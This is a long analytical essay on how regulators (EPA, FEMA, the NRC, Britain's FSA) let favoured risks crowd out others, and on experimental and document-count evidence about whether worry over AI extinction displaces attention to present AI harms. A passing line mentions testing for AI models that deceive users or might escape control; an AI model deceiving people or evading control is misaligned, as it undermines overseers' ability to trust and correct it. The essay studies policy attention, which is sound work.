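In 1986 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, asked 75 of the agency's professionals to compare environmental problems with one another, according to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*. Their 1987 report, *Unfinished Business*, was the first comparative risk analysis, according to Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*. In such an analysis, officials rank problems by the harm each causes and then consider where to direct their efforts.

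The staff divided the field into 31 problem areas that roughly matched existing programmes, such as pesticide residues on food and workers' exposure to toxic chemicals. For each area they considered four kinds of risk: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and corroded buildings. They kept the four separate because they had no agreed way to compare different kinds of harm, such as fish deaths and cancer cases.

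The agency's staff ranked indoor air pollution and global warming relatively high and hazardous waste sites relatively low. Opinion polls showed that the public ranked them the other way round. The staff concluded that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". Congress's auditor, the GAO, noted that spending followed the same pattern, with far less going to indoor air pollution and pesticides than their risk would suggest. Much of the money for waste came from Superfund, a clean-up programme that Congress created in 1980 after the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump.

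This mismatch does not prove that the EPA spent its money badly, because the staff measured only the risk that remained under existing controls. Suppose waste would kill 1,000 people a year without controls, and a programme prevents 900 of those deaths. Indoor air kills 300 and has no programme. Indoor air ranks above waste, by 300 deaths to 100, but moving the whole budget to it would bring back 900 deaths to prevent at most 300. Moving a small part might still be right, if the last $10 million spent on waste saves two people and the first $10 million spent on indoor air would save 50. The ranking did not show how many lives such a move would save. Morgenstern explained that the staff had left out how controllable each risk was, partly to keep the project manageable. The omission also made the project less threatening to the people taking part, because the results stopped short of recommending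 priorities.

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's scientific advisers to review the ranking in *Unfinished Business*, and the EPA Science Advisory Board published *Reducing Risk* in 1990. But better science alone could not fix the mismatch between the agency's priorities and the risks. The GAO traced the mismatch partly to a legal form of lock-in, in which a dozen or so environmental statutes, each with its own standards, left the agency little flexibility to set priorities by risk. Supporters of compulsory cost-benefit analysis also used *Unfinished Business* to argue against environmental rules.

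### Whether public priorities are mistakes

The EPA's magazine, EPA Journal (1991), discussed whether Congress and the agency should rely more on science in setting priorities. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, made the best-known case for doing so in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He argued that American regulators chose their subjects almost at random, influenced by history, politics and publicity, and spent huge sums removing the last small part of one risk while larger risks went unaddressed. He wanted a small, politically insulated group of experienced civil servants to compare risks across agencies and move resources to where they would save more lives.

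Critics replied that public priorities express values as well as beliefs about facts. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that lay people sometimes lack information about hazards, but that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out. He, Kahan and others later developed this argument in an objection to Sunstein.

The EPA's method gives some support to this reply. The staff deliberately ignored whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily, whether the risk was fairly distributed and how much society benefited from the activity that caused it. Suppose that a dangerous hobby and a company's secret waste dump each kill ten people a year. A ranking by deaths would place them equally, but a voter who wants officials to deal with the dump first isn't making a mistake about the number of deaths.

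The reply works less well for global warming, about which the American public expressed little concern in the 1980s. Nobody can opt out of a changing climate, and much of the harm falls on people who did little to cause it. The values that justify extra attention to waste dumps would therefore also justify extra attention to global warming. The public's low concern probably reflected unfamiliarity more than considered judgement. Breyer and his critics could both be right about the same list of priorities. When experts and the public rank AI risks differently, anyone comparing the rankings likewise has to separate differences in values from unfamiliarity with the risks.

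### Terrorism and hurricanes

Under President Clinton, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) concentrated on preparing for natural disasters and helping people after them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, the largest federal reorganisation since 1946. *The Paradox of Agency Issue Attention* (May and Workman, 2009) notes that this left little doubt about the Bush administration's priorities. FEMA became part of the new department and lost its seat in the cabinet. According to *External Constraints*, a set of university teaching notes, FEMA's director resigned in December 2002, the agency lost its preparedness and mitigation work in 2003, and key staff left in frustration.

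May, Workman and Jones (2008) argue in *Organizing attention* that the way a bureaucracy organises attention affects how it responds when politicians demand new priorities. FEMA's director had been able to raise concerns about hurricanes directly with the White House. After the merger, those concerns had to pass through a department created in response to terrorism. A hazard can lose attention this way even if its specialists keep their jobs, because fewer powerful people hear from them.

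The evidence that terrorism crowded out natural disasters at FEMA is unusually good, because it seems to have happened twice. Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, reports that the Reagan administration also used FEMA for counter-terrorism, and that work on natural disasters suffered. That work recovered under Clinton, but then counter-terrorism again consumed the agency's budget and skills for natural disasters. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for this pattern than it would be for a single decline, because each change followed a change in the agency's security role. Perrow's article is dated August 2005, the month Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, and its abstract doesn't mention the storm, so hindsight probably had little influence on his judgement.

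Still, terrorism explains only part of the loss. In April 2001, five months before the attacks, the White House budget director announced plans to privatise much of FEMA's work. The agency would probably have shrunk somewhat without the attacks, so comparing it with its best years under Clinton overstates how much the focus on terrorism crowded out.

Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Perrow described trucks without supplies driving around for days past people who had no food or water. FEMA's priorities can help explain that failure of relief, but not the flood, which followed the collapse of levees that another agency had built.

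The failure does not show that the government was wrong to take terrorism more seriously. The political scientist Thomas Birkland observes that specialists had discussed the risk for years, and that the attacks added little information about it but greatly changed how the public saw it. He adds that one could argue terrorism had received too little attention before. If so, the mistake was to correct this by weakening the government's capacity to handle hurricanes.

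That capacity partly came back. In 2006 Congress passed a law that returned preparedness work to FEMA and protected the agency's place within the department. The Rockefeller Institute found that by 2008 the post-2001 changes to emergency management had been moderated and in some respects thwarted. Federal disaster relief had rested on statute since 1950, and a new priority could not easily remove the support of the states that depended on it.

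### Large pipe breaks and small ones

American nuclear regulators of the 1970s concentrated on one dramatic kind of catastrophe, the sudden break of a huge pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, traced this focus to the natural question of what the worst possible equipment failure would be. Officials and companies studied such breaks at length, designed plants to survive them, and came to believe that smaller failures needed less analysis.

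That was unsound because a small break is not simply a milder large one. As the commission explained in *Attitudes and Practices*, the two test different things. A large break requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it. A small break develops slowly, so people have time to intervene and also to make things worse.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours while they cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor was severely damaged. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the cooling on. But it also found that poor training, unclear procedures and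 a confusing control room had contributed to the operators' errors.

Regulators had largely left operators out of their analysis. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the inquiry that this had seemed cautious because people thought of the operator as "a force for good". That reasoning assumed that operators would never do harm.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had information about small breaks but had not put them on its agenda. Thomas Pigford, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, stressed in his *Supplemental View* that engineers had analysed and predicted accidents of this type. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. After reviewing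 eight investigations, GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, given its strategy.

It is less certain that large breaks crowded out small ones. The two competed for the time of the staff who reviewed licence applications, and the commission found that the NRC had given large breaks most of its attention. But the commission also described a more general complacency. After years without evident harm to any member of the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction. Regulators with that conviction might have neglected small breaks even if nobody had worried about large ones.

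The NRC quickly changed its agenda after the Three Mile Island accident. It imposed new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and the industry set up its own body to inspect how companies ran their plants. *Three Mile Island*, by the historian J. Samuel Walker, calls the accident the most important single event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

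### Bank customers and bank failure

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had two main jobs. It checked whether firms treated customers fairly (conduct regulation) and whether they had enough capital and cash to survive losses (prudential regulation). The same teams did both for each large bank.

Before 2007 the FSA gave priority to conduct, for reasons that made sense at the time. Firms had sold unsuitable pensions, mortgage products and investments to large numbers of people, and the FSA responded with its Treating Customers Fairly initiative, which ran from 2004 to 2008. Banks looked safe, and regulators around the world believed that financial innovation had made the system more stable. Ministers also wanted gentle supervision to keep London competitive, and in May 2005 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Tony Blair, the prime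 minister, complained that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business, the FSA's chairman wrote to reassure him that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks.

The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) is a rare source because its review team counted what the regulator's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007.

| Items before the FSA's board | Total | On bank soundness |
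|---|---|---|
| Major topics for discussion | 61 | 1 |
| Items in the chief executive's report | 110 | 1 |
| Items from the director responsible for major banks | 229 | 5 |

Even the five items in the last row had little to do with the danger of a bank failing. Three were about European rules. The other two covered rival bids by Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and which country's regulator would take charge. Board members later recalled informal talks about the health of the banks that were not recorded in the minutes, but they had thought the risks manageable.

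Staffing followed the same priorities. The team supervising RBS had the equivalent of seven people in January 2005 and 4.5 in October 2007, when the bank completed one of the largest cross-border takeovers in history. A year later RBS ran out of funding, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. By June 2011 the team had 23 people.

Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, concluded in *The Turner Review* (2009) that the FSA's supervision of banks had been biased towards conduct. He warned that in good times a focus on conduct "may crowd out prudential" work. The FSA's later inquiry into RBS also found that the customer initiative had taken much of the team's time while the risks to the bank were growing.

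The regulator's own account also contains reasons to doubt that conduct work was the main reason banks got little attention. If the board thought banks were safe, it might have neglected them even without customer scandals. The inquiry thought that any plan for tougher capital rules before mid-2007 would almost certainly have met extensive complaints about damage to London's competitiveness. Freeing staff from conduct work might therefore have led to a smaller FSA rather than closer supervision of banks.

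The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from within prudential regulation. In 2003 the FSA published a paper that acknowledged weaknesses in its rules on liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank needs when lenders withdraw. In April 2004 it decided not to follow up with proposals, recording the higher priority of reforming capital rules as one of its reasons. That reform, known as Basel II, occupied much of the FSA's specialist staff in 2006 and 2007. The immediate cause of RBS's failure was a run on its liquidity.

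The same FSA, with the same double remit, greatly strengthened its prudential supervision of insurers between 2002 and 2004, after the insurer Equitable Life nearly collapsed. A combined regulator could evidently attend to firms' soundness when a recent failure had made the danger clear.

### Splitting a regulator as a remedy

In June 2010 the new UK government decided to break up the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Its *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010) argued that conduct and prudential work need different cultures and are hard to combine in one organisation. Since April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has supervised the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has regulated how firms behave. A committee at the Bank watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, a task no single institution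 had been responsible for.

A combined regulator receives customer complaints every day, but banks rarely fail, so a manager who moves staff from soundness to complaints looks responsible. The head of the PRA can't do this, because handling complaints is not the PRA's job. Turner expected the split to keep attention on soundness even when most of the world thought the risk was low.

The split has drawbacks, which Turner had set out in 2009. Firms must deal with two regulators, and each may miss problems that span both jobs. Reckless lending, for example, harms borrowers and weakens the bank. Turner saw no sign that countries with a particular structure had come through the crisis better. He cited Spain, where the central bank supervised banks, and Canada, where a separate agency did. Spain's banks needed a European rescue in 2012, so only the Canadian example still holds. In 2009 the FSA's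 board favoured a milder remedy, separate sub-boards for conduct and soundness within one organisation, but it postponed the change until after the election and never tried it.

Nobody can say how much the split has achieved, because international capital rules became much stricter at about the same time. The FSA estimated that RBS's core capital ratio at the end of 2007 was about 2% under the new definition, compared with the 9.5% that the largest banks would now need in normal times. The stricter rules alone might have saved RBS, even under the old regulator.

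Splitting a regulator also leaves two kinds of neglect in place. First, risks within one mandate still compete for attention, as capital and liquidity did. The American nuclear case supports this, because the preoccupation with large breaks continued after Congress had separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion by creating the NRC, which opened in 1975. Second, a split does not protect against pressure that reaches both bodies at once. The Treasury now plans to set both British regulators shorter deadlines for approving firms and to require long-term strategies from them, as part of a programme to support growth and competitiveness, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT response to Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy cross-cutting reforms consultation* (2026). A similar aim weighed on the FSA before 2007.

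### Which risks lost, and for how long

| Body | Favoured risk | Neglected risk | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Hazardous waste | Indoor air, global warming | At least a decade from 1980 | No clear end; the laws stayed |
| FEMA | Terrorism | Natural disasters | About four years | Katrina and a new law |
| NRC and its predecessor | Large pipe breaks | Small breaks, operator error | Roughly a decade | Three Mile Island |
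| FSA | Treatment of customers | Soundness of banks | About three years | The credit crisis of 2007 |

At the FSA, harm that customers had already suffered displaced the risk of a rare collapse, whereas at FEMA the threat of another spectacular attack displaced storms that return every year. These cases therefore don't support a general rule that present harms crowd out possible catastrophes, or the reverse. The nuclear case doesn't fit this contrast, because both kinds of break could destroy a reactor. It suggests that a safety institute wholly devoted to frontier risk could still neglect an important part of it. For instance, the institute might test what the most capable model could do but pay little attention to tired staff who switch off a safeguard.

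Years without disaster had convinced officials that banking and nuclear power were safe, which helps to explain the neglect of risks there. A quiet period can't explain the neglect in FEMA's case, because four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004 alone. FEMA lost rank, staff and functions, and did not regain them after those hurricanes.

How long a risk stays neglected seems to depend more on law than on how well officials understand the problem. EPA staff recognized the problem with their agency's priorities without a disaster to prompt them, but statutes kept those priorities in place. The FSA had itself chosen to give banks low priority, so it could reverse that decision within months once markets froze, though too late for RBS.

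These comparisons rest on only four cases, and three are famous because something went wrong. An inquiry that finds neglect after a disaster can't show whether neglect made disaster more likely, because that depends on how often closely watched risks also lead to disaster. For example, five of 1,000 neglected risks might lead to disaster over ten years. Neglect would have made no difference if five of 1,000 closely watched risks did too, but it would have made disaster five times as likely if only one did.

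Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, while the officials they criticise had to pick it out from many others. The FSA's report on RBS has a further weakness, since the regulator was judging its own past while defending a larger budget and a new approach. Successful priorities leave much less evidence, because inquiries usually follow accidents that happened, not ones that were prevented. The NRC's long attention to large pipe breaks, for example, may have prevented one.

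## Experiments on whether concern about one risk displaces another

Investigators of a past failure have to guess what officials would have done if another risk had not taken their attention. Researchers can measure something close to this in an experiment by choosing at random who hears about a risk. The people who hear nothing show how much concern there would have been without that information. This provides the quantity missing from the staffing example, *B\**, at least for concern among the people in the experiment.

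### The dispute over distraction

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, hosted by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). "Stochastic Parrots" is their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that fear of imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They said the letter left out harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They also said that immigrants facing automated border surveillance and gig workers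 struggling to pay their bills were among the people who deserved a say.

That June, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line the philosopher Huw Price quotes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

These critics claim that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment, and that those effects draw effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes this causal claim step by step. Either step could be wrong. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, in which case the investment would have come without any talk of extinction. And more money for AI doesn't have to mean less work on bias.

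Others make the reverse complaint, that concern about present harms sets back work on catastrophic risk. The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* mostly rejects the idea that one AI worry distracts from another, but it makes an exception for "ethics" concerns, which it says turned the Trump administration and many in Congress against the word "safety". One reader adds that people who see a present harm as the real problem may draw money and talent away from work on catastrophic risk. Neither the essay nor the reader offers data for these claims.

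A third group thinks the two concerns can help each other. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For instance, a rule that made companies report serious incidents could satisfy both someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about loss of control. Stix and Maas warn that if the two camps treat officials' attention as zero-sum, officials may come to see them as rival interest groups and discount both. They cite the scientists who united against missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. They also cite nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 may have reduced the field's influence. These few chosen cases illustrate the argument more than they test it.

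*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms can make catastrophes more likely or worse. For example, a pandemic would be harder for a government to manage if its citizens no longer believed any news. If that is right, some work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk, though a team would still have to choose which present harms to work on first.

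### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

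Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

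Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability" to cause each outcome, but Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the answers mixed perceived likelihood with perceived impact. In the second, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third used all three measures.

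The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If no headline had any effect, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four "significant" results by chance, so the last column gives *p*-values corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | *p* | Corrected *p* |
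|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
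| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but their concern about immediate risks mostly stayed the same. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones and rated the impact of the two about equally, whichever headlines they had read.

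Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, but only one of the six remains significant after the correction. The LessWrong essay therefore overstates the evidence when it concludes that warnings about extinction clearly raise concern about present harms as well.

The drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold after correction. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its estimate was +0.11 (*p* = 0.45), which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, excluding a drop of 0.42. But the third experiment was run in the United States with no British participants, so it would have missed the drop if the effect came mainly from the British half of the second experiment.

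The opposite complaint, that talk of small harms displaces concern about large ones, remains unresolved. Hoes and Gilardi had a group they could use to test this, because its members read only about immediate risks. A chart in their article shows how that group rated existential risks, but the main text reports no test of whether the headlines changed those ratings.

### Why ratings are not budgets

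A participant can rate every risk ten out of ten, but a manager with 100 inspectors has to divide them among the risks. Suppose a participant rates bias at 8 and extinction at 4, reads the headlines, and then rates them 8 and 6. Her concern about bias hasn't fallen, but if she had to divide 100 inspectors in proportion to her ratings, bias would get 57 instead of 67. An experiment that finds no drop in concern about a risk therefore doesn't rule out a cut in the staff assigned to it.

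Staff can also move without anyone's concern changing. FEMA's loss of capacity to deal with hurricanes after 2001 did not depend on its hurricane specialists worrying less about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people misjudge AI by treating it as human, likewise takes the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. In the university's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

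The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since dropped it, for institutions too. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong essay, he distinguishes individual opinion from the coalitions that lobby for policy, and says that since 2023 the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to cooperate. His view carries some weight because he used to argue the opposite. But it rests on his reading of the policy record, and he reached it more than a year before the article came out.

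Reading five headlines is also a brief exposure. Kestin and Soares (2026) tested a longer one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, gave a talk at Harvard. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and the survey had no questions about present harms. The results suggest that longer exposure can considerably raise newcomers' estimates of the risk, but they don't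 show whether newcomers become less concerned about other issues.

### Worry and attention

Psychologists had argued about displacement long before the dispute over AI. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term "finite pool of worry" to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who in 1991 described how worry about one risk falls as worry about another rises. Weber (2006) applied the idea to climate change in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*. She argued that campaigners have reason to raise alarm about global warming because people who aren't alarmed about a hazard don't take precautions. She also cautioned that they should do so carefully, since concern about other risks may fall.

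COVID-19 was a strong test of whether one worry displaces another, since it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within weeks. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares answers from 1,858 people across the United Kingdom who were surveyed about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

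Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from the UK, with a different result. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

People probably did write fewer tweets about the climate. Otherwise, the total number of tweets would have had to more than double for the climate's share to fall this much. Lockdown had also ended the mass protests that gave people something to write about, so competition from the virus may not account for the whole fall.

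Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished attention from worry in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using surveys, tweets and news from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Their earlier conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person's worry about the virus increased, their worry about the climate tended to increase too.

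Attention fell even more on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) counted every link Americans shared there, and report in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that sharing of climate stories fell by 80% in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

Some evidence supports a finite pool of worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review it in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, a study of Ukrainians in wartime. Concern about climate change seems to have dropped in Britain and the United States during the recession after 2008, and slightly in Norway during the pandemic. In survey experiments by Genschel and colleagues, Europeans who read about climate change together with COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read about climate change alone. In another experiment, however, the war in Ukraine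 did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. Genschel's result deserves more weight here than another survey of worry would, because policy support is closer than worry to what a government acts on.

An oversight body's agenda resembles attention more than worry because staff time, like newspaper space, is limited. An official can worry deeply about two risks at once, but time spent on one is unavailable for the other. The research on COVID-19 therefore supports the critics' argument more than the Zurich experiments do, although it concerns other risks. Unlike the public, however, an alarmed government can increase the time available by hiring more people.

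In the poster's results, attention to COVID-19 also went with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more attention to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic was making worse. A new danger may therefore draw attention to connected problems and away from unconnected ones. The same may be true of AI risks. Tests for deception are relevant both to chatbots that manipulate users and to models that might escape control, so attention to one of these risks could easily help the other. Biased hiring software and AI help for weapons makers share a technology but are less connected, because they involve different victims, experts and remedies.

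### Warnings that mobilise

If worry about extinction doesn't displace other worries, that may be because people don't worry about it much to begin with. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives. Parents can more easily imagine a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

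The four authors work for organisations with a stake in the answer: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so the result is awkward for their own side, which makes deliberate slanting less likely. But they were looking for an effective message, and their test ranks themes by appeal. It doesn't measure whether a person who becomes alarmed about risks to children then cares less about weapons.

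Their strategy depends on that untested point. They propose to mobilise people around everyday concerns, and expect the resulting pressure to produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A legislature could just as well respond to alarm about children by setting an age limit for companion chatbots and then do nothing more. The campaign would then have helped put a present harm on the agenda without reducing the risk that most worried its organisers. It might even have used up the time the legislature had for AI that year.

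### Emails to state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the experiment that comes closest to official agendas. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank and emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices to find out what makes legislators engage with a technical subject.

Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned six versions of the email. Each version contained a story, expert information or, as the control, background on the think tank. Each also presented AI as an issue of either economic and technological competition or ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. They then recorded who clicked on the linked material and who registered for or attended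 a webinar for legislators.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the control, and stories raised it by 34%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with a story. In a later blog post for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff reported a 30% increase for stories. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff add in the post that this held regardless of party. Offices in more professional legislatures responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

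Stories did about as well as fact sheets with legislators, whereas a crude version of Kuran and Sunstein's theory, in which legislators simply follow the most memorable case, would predict a clear advantage for stories. Legislators also responded equally to messages about ethics and economics. This counts against the idea that they only pay attention to talk of competitiveness, at least when a subject is new and few people are writing to them about it. By 2026 many more groups were competing for their attention.

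These results don't measure displacement, because each office received only one version and nobody recorded what its staff put aside to read it. The two frames also don't match the dispute over whether frontier risks distract from other risks, because competition with China is not a frontier risk. A follow-up could send half the offices a briefing on AI-aided weapons and, a week later, send all of them one on biased hiring software. If the offices that received the weapons briefing opened the hiring briefing less often than the others did, the first briefing would have crowded out the second on a small scale.

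Even that would apply to the people who write mandates, not to the managers who assign an agency's staff. A click is also weak evidence of how someone would vote.

### The missing experiment on regulators

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether concern about one AI risk displaces concern about another among regulators, safety institute staff or other officials. Recent studies of officials use surveys. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), which is about party conflict, combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of state laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares survey waves from 2022 and 2023. Surveys like these can show that officials care more about one risk than another, but not whether concern about the first reduced concern about the second.

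Conjoint experiments are a suitable way to test whether concern about one risk displaces concern about another. People judge invented policy packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can infer what they will give up to get something else. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, that covered trade-offs such as innovation against safety and public oversight against self-regulation. The participants were ordinary citizens, and the experiment did not test the choice between present harms and frontier risks.

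Researchers could ask officials directly how they would allocate staff. Half the officials would read a briefing on frontier risk and half would read one unrelated to AI. All of them would then divide 100 hypothetical posts among several AI risks and other duties. The second group's average allocation to discrimination would be *B\**, and crowding out would be the amount by which the first group's average fell below it. However, officials might divide hypothetical posts more freely than real ones.

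Finding enough officials would be hard. If answers for discrimination had a standard deviation of 15 posts, a study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of five posts. That is about 280 officials, more than twice the number of legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey.

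## What official documents and statements pay attention to

Officials may be hard to recruit for experiments, but they publish a great deal, and researchers can count how often they write about each risk. These counts cover far more material than a survey does. However, they measure how much officials write about a risk, not how much staff or money they devote to it.

### Ethics in the early American strategies

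Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its website AI.gov. The documents ran to about 2,300 pages and came mostly from the White House and executive agencies. Schiff labelled each relevant paragraph with the problems and solutions it discussed and with its "issue frame", meaning whether it presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or rivalry between countries.

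Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 of the 63 documents and ethics in only 12, although the innovation frame appeared in 59 and the ethics frame in 57. Ethics was prominent in introductions and mission statements, but much less so in passages that proposed action. Officials also tended to value ethics as a means to other goals. They wanted the public to trust AI partly because distrust would slow its adoption.

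The most common "problem" in these documents was the need to realise AI's benefits. Fairness and bias, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values) together made up about 16% of the problems. That share depends on Schiff's categories, which put privacy, transparency, trust, safety and accountability in a separate "hybrid" group because officials usually discussed them as aids to innovation. Counting those as ethical problems too would make the share much higher.

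Schiff also counted 274 references to focusing events. About 96% concerned events such as technical advances, victories at games and military rivalry, and only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. The documents hardly mentioned biased facial recognition or wrongful arrests, although the press had covered both widely. They also hardly mentioned Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about advanced AI. Publicity therefore seems to have done little to get either present harms or frontier risks into these documents. Schiff allows that scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without executive agencies writing about them.

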